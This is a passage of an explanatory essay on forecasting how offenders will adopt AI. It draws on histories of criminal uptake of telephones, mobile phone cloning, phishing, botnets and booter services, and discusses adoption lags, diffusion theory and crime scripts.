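# Forecasting criminal uptake of AI from how offenders adopted earlier technologies

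## What is being forecast, and the ideas the forecast rests on

Offenders have long used new technologies, including telephones, the internet, automated attack tools and cryptocurrency, for fraud, theft and extortion. Court cases, police files, company reports and newspapers recorded some of what happened each time. A forecast of criminal uptake uses those records to estimate how soon offenders will use a new artificial intelligence (AI) ability, which offenders will use it, and for what crimes. Banks, police forces, legislators and the companies that build AI models all act on some answer to these questions, usually without having written it down.

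Criminal uptake of AI is harder to define than it looks. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) mentions a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management which claimed that 80% of ransomware, the software extortionists use to lock up a victim's files, was now "AI-enabled". Experienced security professionals quickly debunked the claim, but even a careful researcher would struggle to test it without knowing what "AI-enabled" means. The term could cover both a gang that once asked a chatbot to tidy up a ransom note and a gang whose software picks its own victims.

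### Four stages of uptake

Uptake means offenders' use of a technology to commit crime, and an analyst can date it at any of four stages. The adoption lag is the time from when a technology becomes cheaply available to when offenders reach a specified stage.

The choice of stage matters a lot. For example, suppose a cheap program that can copy anyone's handwriting from a single page goes on sale in January 2030.

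| Stage of uptake | What marks it | The handwriting program | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recorded use | One documented crime | November 2030: a court hears of a forged will | 10 months |
| Repeated use | Unconnected offenders use it, more than once | July 2032: police in three countries hold some forty cases | 2½ years |
| Sale as a product or service | Someone sells it to offenders who need not understand it | January 2034: a forum seller offers forged letters by the page | 4 years |
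| Routine use | It has become an ordinary way to commit that crime | January 2039: examiners find it behind most forged wills | 9 years |

A forecaster who had said "within a year" and one who had said "most of a decade" could both claim to have been right.

Each of the four dates is imperfect. First recorded use depends on one case coming to light, and a single curious person can produce that case, so it is weak evidence of what other offenders are doing. Routine use matters most for losses, but it has no exact start date. Sale can come out of order because sellers can advertise a tool before anyone has committed a crime with it, and some sellers on criminal forums are swindling their customers. Products such as "FraudGPT" and "WormGPT" drew heavy press coverage when, as Dupont and colleagues point out, researchers still had little evidence of how offenders tested or used AI.

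### Uptake, uplift and harm

Uplift is the extra success, speed or scale that a technology gives an offender over the best means already available. If a fraudster switches from a copied template to a chatbot and the same number of victims reply, uptake has increased but the chatbot has provided no uplift.

Harm, meaning what victims lose, is a third quantity, and a tool with few users can cause more of it than a widely adopted one. In a made-up example, 1,000 fraudsters who each take £50,000 a year adopt a writing tool that raises their takings by 2%, so victims lose an extra £1 million a year. Five other offenders adopt a different tool and increase their takings from £100,000 to £2 million a year each, so victims lose an extra £9.5 million.

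That sum leaves out newcomers. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a paper for the British Home Office, Felson and Clarke (1998) observe that a shop that makes shoplifting easy increases it both by drawing in more people and by making each thief more efficient. A new tool can have both effects. It may add little for a practised offender who already has very good means, but a great deal for someone who could not otherwise have committed the crime. Misuse evaluations test whether an AI model would materially help someone to cause harm. They are meant to measure uplift, and a high score does not show how many people will use the model for crime.

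### Why count past cases

Analysts usually forecast criminal use of AI by looking at what a new system can do and imagining what an offender would do with it. An alternative is to look at what happened when offenders gained access to earlier technologies. Forecasters call that set of earlier cases a reference class.

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US defence research agency, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the plot and the author's style are singular information, while the sales figures of other novels are distributional. People rely mainly on singular information even when it is sparse and unreliable, and Kahneman and Tversky judged this neglect of past outcomes to be perhaps the major error of intuitive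 prediction.

The planning scholar Flyvbjerg (2006) retells Kahneman's own story about this in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. A team in Israel was writing a curriculum for a new high-school subject, and each member wrote down how long the work would take, with guesses from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had needed. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway. It took eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

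The expert had known this all along and had still guessed with the others. Part of the reason is that a plan stays on schedule only if nothing goes wrong, and while each possible mishap is unlikely, the chance of at least one is often substantial. Forecasts that tell a story about a crime have the same weakness. If a predicted fraud needs five things to go right for the offender, each with an independent 80% chance, all five will go right only about a third of the time. A story can also predict adoption that is too slow, because offenders may find a route the analyst hasn't thought of. Counting past cases gives some protection against both mistakes, because the dates when earlier offenders adopted a technology already reflect whatever went wrong or right for them.

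It also gives some protection against forecasters who have a motive to distort. Flyvbjerg blames bad project forecasts on honest optimism and, where political pressure is high, on deliberate misstatement by people who want their project approved. Some parties have a stake in crime forecasts too. Dupont and colleagues describe a security industry with a well-documented habit of selling products through fear, uncertainty and doubt.

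### How the correction works

Kahneman and Tversky did not want experts to throw their own judgement away. Their procedure has five steps: choose a reference class; estimate the average and the spread of outcomes in it; make an intuitive guess about the present case; estimate how well such guesses usually predict outcomes; and pull the guess toward the class average accordingly. In symbols,

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (guess − class average),

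where ρ is the correlation between guesses and outcomes. With ρ at 1 the guess stands, and with ρ at 0 the expert should simply give the average. Where no track record exists, they offer a rough substitute. Ask how often the expert could say which of two cases will come out higher, call that share *p*, and use 2*p* − 1. In their example a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, the average for its type is 4,000, and the publisher would order pairs of manuscripts correctly 80% of the time. That makes ρ about 0.6 and the corrected estimate 8,800.

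The same sum works for an adoption lag. Suppose offenders took six years on average to bring past technologies into routine use, and an analyst, impressed by a new AI tool, expects one year. If that analyst could tell which of two technologies offenders would adopt faster 65% of the time, ρ is about 0.3 and the corrected estimate is 4½ years. (These figures are invented too.)

Ranges also need correcting, because people tend to make them too narrow. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the answer, the answer should fall outside it about 2% of the time. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, it typically did so more than 25% of the time. They recommend starting with the range for the whole class and multiplying its width by √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.95 when ρ is 0.3. So if past lags ran from one year to fifteen, the analyst's knowledge of the new tool would narrow the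 range only from fourteen years to about thirteen and a half. The formula assumes bell-shaped data, which adoption lags probably are not, but it is still true that a modest ability to predict hardly narrows the range.

Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures. Engineers and planners have since done a good deal of that work. *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 paper by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviewed 61 articles, most of them on construction, transport and energy projects. The method usually beat conventional estimates, for example on 420 public buildings in Turkey. But a study of Icelandic roads found no pressing reason to switch because the existing forecasts were already decent, and one comparison found an advantage only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Some critics also attribute cost overruns more to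 complexity and ordinary error than to bias.

Crime forecasters face two difficulties that road builders mostly avoid. The first is that they have few cases. Cantarelli and colleagues note that a broad class supplies plenty of data but mixes unlike things, and that narrowing it throws data away. For example, "all technologies that offenders have used" is broad and muddled, while "cheap software that imitates a person" may contain two or three members. The second difficulty is novelty. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that their method is very unlikely to predict an outcome beyond anything yet seen, and Flyvbjerg grants that a suitable class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. If AI really is unlike earlier technologies, forecasts based on them will be misleading.

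There is a partial way round this. Kahneman and Tversky noted that development projects in different industries are hard to compare by cost, but easier to compare by the percentage by which they overran. The adoption lag allows a similar comparison. Nobody can sensibly compare the number of crimes committed by telephone with the number committed using cryptocurrency, but we can compare how many years each technology took to go from cheap availability to a given stage of uptake.

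### How innovations spread

An average lag doesn't show what happens during that lag. For that, forecasters can use a general theory of how new ideas and practices spread through a population, which the sociologist Everett Rogers developed in the early 1960s. Dupont and colleagues apply the theory to cybercrime and set out its three parts.

One part concerns the five steps an individual goes through. For example, a fraudster learns that the handwriting program exists and roughly how it works (knowledge), then forms an opinion of it, often by talking to peers (persuasion). After some trials, the fraudster accepts or rejects it (decision) and, if they accept it, uses it in real frauds (implementation). Finally, the fraudster judges whether it was worth using and keeps it, adapts it or drops it (confirmation). A forum post that asks whether a tool is any good is evidence of persuasion, which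 is two steps before use in real frauds.

Another part concerns the innovation itself. Five attributes, as potential users perceive them, affect how fast it spreads:

- relative advantage: whether it clearly beats what they do already;
- compatibility: whether it suits their needs and values;
- complexity: how hard it is to understand and use (this one slows adoption);
- trialability: whether they can experiment with it first;
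- observability: whether they can see it working for others.

Relative advantage is close to uplift, but it is the benefit that offenders believe a tool offers. They may adopt a useless tool for a while because it has a good reputation, or ignore a powerful one because they don't believe it works. The list also gives a reason to treat sale as a product as a separate stage. Cybercrime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of attack tools and support to people who could not build them. It removes most of the complexity for buyers, and a cheap monthly rental lets them try a tool before committing to it.

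The last part concerns the whole population over time. Rogers sorted adopters by how early they adopt: innovators (2.5%), early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). The percentages come from dividing a bell curve at whole standard deviations from the average adoption date. Plotted over time, the cumulative share (2.5%, 16%, 50%, 84%, 100%) forms an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Early adopters are especially important because others respect their opinion and copy them. Dupont and colleagues caution that the shares are only indicative and that a real curve may be steeper or flatter.

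At the bottom of the S-curve, a forecaster cannot tell an innovation that is about to take off from one that will not. The curve also shows adoption as a percentage of some total, which nobody knows for crime because there is no census of offenders such as fraudsters.

Criminal markets also differ from the farms and clinics where diffusion researchers did much of their early work. Offenders have many adversaries and few people they can trust, so they have reason to hide what works. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a paper on generative AI in cybercrime, finds that the underground is a far harsher environment for new ideas than legitimate start-ups are, because it has no institutions to protect them, weak channels for spreading information, and no major source of outside investment. These conditions should slow uptake, but fraudsters can also adopt a tool without legal review or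 procurement rules, which should speed it up. Theory can't show which effect is larger, so answering that requires cases where the dates of adoption are known.

### A theory criminologists left on the shelf

Criminologists have mostly not plotted these curves. According to Dupont and colleagues, they have been more interested in how people become delinquent, and how they stop, than in how new methods of crime appear and spread. Social learning theory, the field's main account of imitation, treats what people learn as a choice between conforming and deviating. This works tolerably for street crime, where methods change little, but poorly for cybercrime, where attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Dupont and colleagues also suspect that scholars may have assumed, out of prejudice, that offenders lack the openness to new ideas and the capacity for abstract thought that go with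 adopting technology.

Exceptions include a 2010 study that used diffusion theory to follow subprime lending fraud through the financial industry, and a 2011 study of illegal music downloading among university students, which found that personal contacts had swayed 80% of those who took it up. But the literature is thin, and AI risk research also neglects criminology. The *International AI Safety Report*, a large survey of AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers criminal misuse as one of its main categories of risk. Dupont and colleagues found no criminology articles among its 1,366 references.

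Dupont and colleagues prefer observing offenders to forecasting what they will do. They argue that offenders are working out now what to do with AI, and that the forums where they discuss it hold rich data, so researchers can move beyond exercises that rate how likely and how severe AI crimes might be. Observation is the better guide to the present, but a legislature drafting a law that takes effect in three years still needs some estimate of how offenders will be using AI by then.

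### Crimes as sequences of steps

Cornish had already suggested in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994) that researchers studying criminal innovation could learn much from Rogers. Cognitive scientists had proposed that people carry scripts for everyday routines, such as eating at a restaurant (enter, wait for a seat, order, eat, pay, leave). Cornish's own contribution was to apply this idea to offences, as the crime script. The stages of a general crime script are preparation, entering the setting, getting the conditions right, the main act, its aftermath and the exit. An analyst who fills in every stage has to consider steps that offenders skip over in interviews and police tend to neglect.

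His fullest example is "ringing", in which thieves steal a car, disguise it and sell it on. After the preparation, the crime has five scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. If thieves can play each scene in two ways, there are 32 (2⁵) possible versions of the crime, but only a few work well enough to become habits. A new technology usually adds a new way to play one scene. A third method of disguise would raise the count from 32 to 48, and most of the 16 additions would probably fail for reasons unrelated to the disguise.

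Scripts help forecasters find a crime's bottleneck, the step that limits how often offenders can complete it. For example, a gang might be able to send 1,000 fraudulent messages a day but control only enough bank accounts to receive ten payments. Software that writes 10,000 messages would not make the gang richer, because the bottleneck is the accounts. The tool could reach routine use and losses would barely change. Scripts also show where defenders can intervene. A table from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, adapted from Cornish, matches countermeasures to the steps of a car theft, with immobilisers against starting the engine, exit barriers against leaving the car park and tracking systems for afterwards.

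Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, later objected that the psychological concept behind scripts was unclear and too narrow for the research based on it. The objection matters if a script is meant to describe an offender's thinking, but a forecaster needs only the ordered list of steps.

Scripts also give some indication of who will adopt a technology first. In 1993 British joyriders used a radio scanner to follow police movements and then rammed the police cars one after another. Cornish thought they had probably bought the scanner as a precaution in other crimes. If so, they already had the equipment and the skill when they found a new use for them.

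### Opportunity

The joyriders fit the broader view that crime follows opportunity. Felson and Clarke argue that a typical theft or robbery needs three things in the same place at the same time: a likely offender, a suitable target, and nobody who would get in the way. Crime can therefore rise without offenders becoming more numerous or more wicked. They report that during the burglary wave of the 1960s and 1970s in the United States and western Europe, the best predictor of each year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale.

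Felson and Clarke cite evaluations of preventive measures, which usually found that little crime was displaced to other places or methods and never found complete displacement. They use this evidence to answer critics who have long argued that opportunity only decides where and when determined people offend. If Felson and Clarke are right that blocking opportunities reduces total crime, a technology that makes some crime easier should increase it, rather than just giving existing offenders a different way to commit crimes they would have committed anyway.

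Opportunities for crime are also very specific. Car thefts for joyriding, for parts and for sale abroad are different crimes with different requirements, even where the law treats them alike. A forecast therefore has to name an ability, an offence and a stage of uptake, because a forecast of "AI crime" in general is too broad to be useful.

Felson and Clarke argue that a mass-produced product passes through innovation, growth, a mass market and saturation, and that thieves take most interest in the two middle phases, when many people want one and not everybody has one. This cycle describes things that people steal, so despite its resemblance to Rogers's S-curve, it may not fit the tools they use to commit crimes. A tool need not lose its appeal once everyone owns one, and saturation may even help the offender, who can then reach every household. Some technologies are both targets and tools.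 Cornish cites the "phone phreaks", hobbyists who learned to make calls without paying for them. In the 1980s some of them moved on to breaking into computers, and using the telephone network covertly and for free became part of how they got in.

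## Dating how offenders took up telephones and automatic calling

Mobile phones, like the network that the phone phreaks explored, gave offenders both something to steal and a tool for other crimes. In the United States in the 1990s, thieves cloned phones by copying the identity of a paying customer's phone into a second handset, so the customer got the bill. This fraud is unusually easy to follow from beginning to end. *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US* (Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff, 2001) reports that it was costing about $800 million a year by 1995 and that the industry had virtually eliminated it by the end of the decade.

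### How cloning spread

An analogue mobile phone regularly broadcast its telephone number and a serial number set by the manufacturer, and the network connected any phone that sent a matching pair. The House Judiciary Committee's *Cellular Telephone Fraud* (1997) records a congressional hearing at which a Secret Service agent demonstrated the fraud live. A modified shop-bought scanner had picked up the numbers of 86 phones in about an hour. A small box that cost about $1,000 on the street then wrote one of the pairs into another phone in under 30 seconds, and the chairman made a call on it.

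American mobile service began in 1983. The first fraud is hard to date, but it was probably "tumbling", in which an altered phone sent a different serial number with each call. According to RCR Wireless' *The Crime Defined*, tumbling was the first fraud to hurt the industry seriously, and carriers nearly eliminated it by checking that the phone number and serial number matched before connecting each call. After that, offenders needed a real customer's pair of numbers, which they could capture with a scanner.

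The later stages are clearer. The Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association (CTIA), the carriers' trade body, told the committee that fraud first became significant in 1990, when substantial numbers of offenders began using scanners. That puts repeated use seven years after launch. By the middle of the decade, offenders were selling cloned phones as a product. RCR Wireless' *Both Bandits and Crimefighters Are Sophisticated in Fraud Fight* reports that the street price of a cloned phone fell from $1,500 to $500 or less once sellers had menu-driven software. A Kentucky man whose case dates from 1995 openly advertised clones at $150. Some sellers charged extra for a stolen number that no other customer was using. By then cloning was arguably routine, at least among drug dealers, who valued phones that police could not trace to them and threw each one away after a day or two.

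The lag to repeated use was at most seven years, because the count starts in 1983, when mobile phones were not yet cheap. The country had roughly 340,000 subscribers in the mid-1980s and 38 million a decade later. Cloners set up their scanners near busy roads, tunnels and airports, where many phones were transmitting, so the crime paid poorly until many people owned mobile phones. The best starting point for the lag would be the date when modified scanners became cheap, but the hearing and the trade press give prices only from the 1990s, when the crime was well under way.

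### What the loss figures can bear

Estimates of the yearly losses disagree badly.

| Year | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $365 million | (one estimate only) |
| 1995 | $500 million | $800 million |
| 1996 | $650 million | $840 million |
| 1998 | $150 million | $450 million |

The high figure for 1995, from Clarke and colleagues, covers only cloning and tumbling. The low figure, from an industry survey, covers all mobile phone fraud, so the narrower category has the larger total. For 1998, *Is Wireless Fraud on the Decline?* (Gregson, 1999) reported a CTIA figure of about $150 million, but in *Fraud Shows First Decline* (Gregson, 1998) the head of fraud prevention at the carrier AirTouch had given $450 million. The AirTouch manager also said that losses were down 62% from $840 million in 1996, but the fall in dollars is only 46%. The 62% matches the fall in fraud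 as a share of revenue, from 4% to 1.5%.

All the estimates put the peak around 1995 or 1996 and show a steep fall by 1998, so a forecaster can use that timing. The rate of increase before the peak is less certain. In the industry survey, losses grew by more than a third between 1994 and 1995 but stayed at about 2.6% of revenue. By those figures, offenders were taking a constant share of a fast-growing business, although a chart of losses in dollars would look like rapid criminal uptake.

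Arrests are also a poor measure. The Secret Service told the committee that it had doubled its arrests every year since 1991, which implies a 32-fold rise by 1996. But the CTIA had trained more than 15,000 law enforcement officials to recognise the crime since 1990, and Congress had added telecommunications offences to the fraud statute in 1994. Some of the increase must reflect police learning to identify cloned phones.

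British figures were based on even narrower data. Two government departments found that 1% of their mobile phones had been cloned in 1994/5. A UK Parliament paper scaled this up to £70 million a year by assuming a similar rate across the country and an average fraudulent bill of £1,000. The result did agree with the losses of 1% of turnover that network operators declared.

### What ended it

Carriers' first defences reduced fraud only temporarily. In New York, one carrier asked customers to enter a secret code before each call. According to RCR Wireless' *Carriers Combating 'Clone 'n Roam' Fraud in Markets*, reported fraud fell by 80% between January and July 1995 and then rose again, partly because offenders had learned to intercept the codes by radio. Software that looked for odd calling patterns, such as calls from New York and Miami 20 minutes apart, could identify a cloned phone within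 a day or two but could not stop its first calls.

Two later defences targeted cloning directly. Radio fingerprinting recognises small quirks in each phone's transmitter that a clone does not share, and it reduced cloning by up to 80% in some large cities. With authentication, the network sends the phone a fresh challenge, and the phone answers using a secret key that it never broadcasts. A thief who records one answer cannot use it for the next call.

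In September 1997, only 30% of phones in use could support authentication, which the CTIA called its "nuclear weapon", yet carriers were already reporting much lower losses. Fingerprinting and the other measures must have caused much of the early decline. Until April 1998, prosecutors had to prove that someone with cloning equipment intended to defraud, so the change in the law came too late to have started the decline. The Kentucky seller escaped conviction because he had advertised so openly that the jury thought he believed his business was legal.

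Clarke and colleagues found little sign that the cloners moved to another fraud. The obvious alternative was subscription fraud, which means opening an account under a false identity and never paying. Gregson quotes industry specialists who doubted that fraud had fallen at all, because carriers often recorded subscription fraud as bad debt. One had heard that about a third of bad debt was really fraud. Cheaper airtime also reduced the dollar value of each stolen call. These are good reasons to distrust the exact size of the fall. Still, the industry later put subscription fraud at a little over $150 million a year, and even double that figure would be well below what cloning had cost.

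### The crime harvest

The British criminologist Ken Pease called this pattern a crime harvest. A company launches a product with little thought for how offenders might abuse it, offenders find out how, and losses grow until somebody adds protection. Clarke and Newman, in their *Introduction* to a book on designing crime out of products, give laptops and cash machines as other examples of new products that can set off small crime waves. The pattern matters to forecasters because criminal use can fall again after it rises, whereas Rogers's S-curve levels off. Here offenders abandoned a technique that most of them would presumably have liked to keep.

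How long a harvest lasts depends partly on who pays for the losses. Mobile carriers did not charge customers for fraudulent calls, so they bore the losses and had a strong reason to spend money on prevention. Clarke and Newman contrast them with car manufacturers, who resisted better security for years while owners suffered the thefts. Even the carriers did not protect their networks completely. A CTIA official asked why a small company would install $10,000 worth of equipment to fix a $2,000 problem. The resulting gaps let some cloners keep working in areas away from the victim's home network.

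### Other telephone crimes

No other telephone crime has a record this complete. The dates below are approximate, and the lags are correspondingly loose.

| Crime | Cheap availability | Stage reached, and lag | Bottleneck removed | What limited growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmaking | Early 20th century | Routine by mid-century; first use unknown | Taking bets in person | Trust between bookmaker and bettor; police raids |
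| Share-selling fraud | Early 20th century | Routine by mid-century; first use unknown | Travelling to the investor | Salesmen's hours |
| Free-call hacking | 1951 | First recorded use in 1961: 10 years | The operator who charged for the call | Skill, then a redesigned network |
| Obscene calls | Mid-20th century | Routine by 1966; first use unknown | Being near the victim | Risk of identification |
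| Mobile phone cloning | After 1983 | Repeated use in 1990: at most 7 years; sale and routine use by about 1995: at most 12 | Obtaining a valid account | Detection, then authentication |
| Telemarketing fraud | 1960s | Routine by the 1980s: about 20 years | The price of distance | Callers' hours |
| Automatic calling | About 2004 | Routine by about 2012: 8 years | Callers' hours and the price of a call | Blocking, unanswered calls, collecting the money |

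Bookmakers and crooked share salesmen took up the telephone early, but nobody can say which did so first. Both had operated before the telephone, and a court that convicted a bookmaker had little reason to record how the bets were placed. Police raids and official inquiries show that the practice was established by a certain date, so they give only an upper limit on the lag in adoption.

Free-call hacking left better evidence because the telephone company was the victim and looked for it. American customers began dialing long-distance calls without an operator in 1951. The network came to control these calls with audible tones on the same line as the conversation, so anyone who could reproduce the tones could route a call without paying. The first "blue box", a device that generated the tones, is usually dated to a seizure in 1961. Hobbyists who had only whistled the tones left no court cases.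 From the 1970s the company moved its control signals to separate channels, which gradually made the boxes useless. Estimates of losses from telephone fraud are much less reliable than these dates. The Australian Institute of Criminology (1996) described statistics on stolen telephone services as scant and could offer only broad totals, such as the equivalent of A$5.3 billion a year for the United States.

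### Obscene calls and caller identification

The record of obscene calls starts only when someone began counting them, so it can't show when the calls themselves began. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Abusive and Harassing Telephone Calls* (1966) contains summaries that the Bell System, then the dominant American telephone company, compiled that February and March. Such calls were certainly common by then. *Deterring Obscene Phone Callers* (Clarke, 1990) cites 52,334 abusive calls that customers reported to Bell in October 1967, of which 11,793 were obscene. Only 78 of the 52,334 led to convictions, so a curve drawn from court records would have missed almost all of them.

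Clarke himself studied what happened when callers began to lose their anonymity. In late 1987 New Jersey Bell started a trial of Caller-ID, which displays the caller's number. Wherever it offered Caller-ID, it also offered Call Trace, which lets a customer record the last caller's number for the authorities. Clarke compared June to September 1989 with the same months of 1988, in 57 telephone exchange areas with the new services and 155 without them.

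Before the new services were available, the company investigated persistent calls by putting a "trap" on the victim's line to log incoming numbers. The number of traps fell by about 70% in the 57 areas, but Call Trace cases replaced many of them, rising from around 10 a month to about 300. Traps and Call Trace cases combined fell by about 25%, compared with 4% elsewhere. The true gap may be slightly larger because six of the 57 areas already had the services in 1988.

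Clarke did not claim that nuisance calls had fallen by a quarter. Staff might have told victims to buy Caller-ID when they would once have set a trap, and customers who could see the number might have warned the caller off without complaining to anyone. Customers used Call Trace 23,728 times in October 1989, far more often than the company opened cases. Only a survey of customers could have shown whether they were getting fewer calls or just complaining less. British figures are distorted in the opposite direction, because a new office that traces callers will produce more recorded offenders even if there are fewer calls. BT opened special bureaux for malicious calls in July 1992, and the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies reported some 2,500 prosecutions and cautions in the period that followed.

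### From sales rooms to automatic calling

Telemarketing fraud grew out of the share-selling rooms once bulk-rate long-distance lines, available from the 1960s, let a salesman in one state call victims across the country. In 1994 Congress passed a law against telemarketing fraud and put consumers' losses at $40 billion a year, without explaining in the statute how it reached that figure. The main limit was labour, because every caller had to be paid and a room of 20 people making 150 calls each could reach only 3,000 households a day.

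Internet telephony and automatic diallers removed most of that cost, so fraudsters could profit from a much lower success rate. A fraud breaks even when the share of calls that succeed equals the cost of a call divided by the average takings from a victim. If a victim loses $500 and each call costs $1 in wages and line charges, the fraudster needs one success in 500 calls. If each call costs a tenth of a cent, one in 500,000 is enough. Recorded messages can therefore be profitable even when nearly everyone hangs up.

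American measures of these calls have diverged. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which runs the national register of people who do not want sales calls, fell from about 5 million in 2021 to about 2 million in 2024. Over the same period, YouMail, a company that sells call-blocking software, estimated that automated calls rose from about 50 billion a year to about 53 billion. YouMail's total overstates crime because it includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders, while complaints understate it because people who no longer answer unknown numbers are less likely to report them.

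Since 2021 large American carriers have had to verify that a caller is entitled to use the number displayed. Similar authentication ended phone cloning, but automated calls have not fallen sharply. A fraudster can rent a genuine number, and verification does not test whether the call is fraudulent. The incentives also differ, because the people who answer the calls, not the carriers, bear most of the losses. Many of these frauds are still limited by the need for a person to take over when a victim responds, but AI voices might do that job too.

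## Dating how offenders took up the internet and automated attack tools

Email made contacting strangers almost free several years before internet telephony did the same for phone calls. Offenders who moved online left better evidence than telephone fraudsters had, because they advertised and argued in writing. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2021), a study of the people who keep criminal services running, Collier, Clayton and colleagues searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from 25 forums and chat sites, going back to 2002.

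### From bulletin boards to marketplaces

In the 1980s, people who broke into computers or swapped illegally copied software met on bulletin boards, computers that others dialled into by telephone to leave messages and files. A 1989 study that Collier and colleagues quote found that most of the programs on these boards were specialised tools that already automated the duller parts of hacking and phone phreaking.

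Crime for profit grew later. In *The Cybercrime Industry* (2025), Lusthaus reports early signs of it in the 1990s but dates its real growth to around 2000, when online marketplaces for stolen card numbers and other data began to attract hundreds and sometimes thousands of members. One likely reason for the delay is that businesses had put little online that was worth stealing. Phone cloners had likewise depended on enough people owning mobile phones.

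The anonymous criminals in these marketplaces could not sue someone who cheated them or easily hurt them. Lusthaus spent seven years interviewing almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former offenders to find out how such criminals came to trade with each other. In small circles, the criminals relied on repeated dealing. A former malware trader from Eastern Europe explained that a partner who has completed a couple of deals will earn more from future ones than from running off with the money.

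Repeated dealing builds trust only between people who already know each other, so the forums created substitutes for it. Buyers rated and reviewed sellers, as on eBay. Stricter forums admitted newcomers only if at least two members vouched for them, and some made those members compensate anyone the newcomer cheated. Administrators heard disputes and banned members who broke the rules, which destroyed the reputation attached to their nicknames. Cheating was still common. One North American told Lusthaus that forums were a last resort, to be used only after asking existing partners for a recommendation.

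These marketplaces appeared roughly two decades after the hackers' boards of the 1980s. That gap is a poor guide to later adoption lags because, once the forums existed, sellers of new tools could use them immediately.

### Advance-fee fraud

In an advance-fee fraud, the victim pays a small sum to release a much larger one that does not exist. Each payment leads to another obstacle and another fee. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) describes how West African fraudsters moved from letters to faxes and then to email, but gives no dates. Nobody seems to have recorded the first fraudulent email. The letters were common by the 1980s and the emails by about 2000. Fraudsters therefore took roughly five years to use email routinely, counting from the mid-1990s, when it began to reach ordinary households. They already had their stories and their ways of collecting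 money, so they had to change only one step of the crime script.

The loss figures are too weak to show how fast the fraud grew. A 2006 report repeated an estimate that the fraud cost the UK £150 million a year. Anderson and colleagues traced this estimate to a 2001 police press release, which had supposedly given it as the losses for 2003. Their own estimate was $50 million, but they admitted that they had no real evidence for it and thought it rather high.

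Email replaced posted letters, but a person still had to win the victim's confidence. The more lucrative frauds often involved face-to-face meetings and occasionally kidnapping. Park (2016), in a doctoral dissertation on these scams, describes a later shift from untargeted emails to approaches aimed at users of dating and classified-advertising sites. Spam filters may partly explain this shift.

### Phishing and phishing kits

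Phishing means posing as a trusted organisation to get people's passwords or card details. Its early dates are unusually precise because Rekouche, who wrote the first public phishing program, recorded them in *Early Phishing* (2011). Rekouche recalls that a handful of teenage hackers spent 1994 pretending to be staff of America Online (AOL), an online service that charged $3.50 an hour. They mostly wanted free access, as the phone phreaks had wanted free calls.

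In January 1995 Rekouche released AOHell, a free program that sent phishing messages automatically. AOL's staff usually disconnected a phisher within five minutes, and the program could reach 200 to 300 people in that time. By September there were dozens of similar programs, and users had carried out thousands of attacks.

This is the fastest uptake of any case so far. The program was free, came with a help file for complete novices and carried almost no risk, because the networks that connected callers to AOL did not pass on their telephone numbers. AOL also let people open accounts without checking their billing details, although smaller services did check, and a vice president defended this as a business decision. Rekouche believes that a very large number of the program's users would never have stolen a password without it. Rekouche is relying on memory and has a stake in the program's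 importance, and there is no independent count of the attacks, but the release date is probably reliable.

Phishers took much longer to reach banks and payment companies. According to EBSCO, the first known phishing attempt to impersonate a financial institution came in June 2001 and used the name of e-gold, an online payment service. That was almost six and a half years after AOHell, and Rekouche also dates the arrival of organised criminals to the early 2000s. The messaging software had been available throughout, but few people banked online in 1995, and a teenager with a stolen bank password would still have needed a way to get the money out.

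Ready-made phishing kits, which package a complete fake website, were circulating by the mid-2000s. *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* (2022), which analysed more than 2,000 kits, describes a small group of expert developers who sell or rent them to a much larger group of phishers. The paper largely assumes this split rather than measuring it, but later evidence is consistent with it. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and found that their main components were very similar or even identical. A large number of kits is therefore weak evidence of a large number of inventors. Some developers also cheated their customers, and *SOK* (2019), a review of phishing research, mentions kits that secretly sent the stolen data to a third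 party.

Phishing was certainly routine by 2007, twelve years after AOHell. A study from that year estimated that between 280,000 and 560,000 people a year gave their details to phishing sites. Its estimate of $320 million in criminal revenue is much less reliable, because it multiplies the higher number of victims by an average loss of $572, which Anderson and colleagues call extremely suspect.

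### Hijacked computers and paid attacks

A botnet is a network of computers that an offender has infected and controls remotely, usually without their owners noticing. The offender can use it to send spam, steal passwords or flood a website with so much traffic that it stops working. In February 2000 a Canadian teenager used hijacked computers to knock several of the best-known American websites offline. In 2004 a gang was using floods of traffic to extort money from online casinos, which paid $4 million before police made arrests. Anderson and colleagues date organised markets for renting botnets to the mid-2000s, about five years after the teenager's attacks.

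The general public could later buy cheap attacks through websites known as booters, which knock a target offline for a fee. Collier and colleagues describe how this market formed. Political protesters had made such attacks famous by jointly using their own computers to attack a target. Splinter groups then used botnets to do it for harassment or amusement, without needing a crowd. The attacks spread to online gamers, some of whom wanted to disconnect their opponents mid-match but lacked the skill or nerve to run a botnet.

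Nobody has firmly dated the first booter, but researchers were studying them by 2013. By 2020, prices started at $20 an attack (van Wegberg, 2020, *Outsourcing Cybercrime*), and some booters sold subscriptions with unlimited attacks. An analyst who studied the casino extortion in 2004 might well have predicted a growing trade in attacks, but probably not that gamers would be such important customers.

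### How selling tools became selling services

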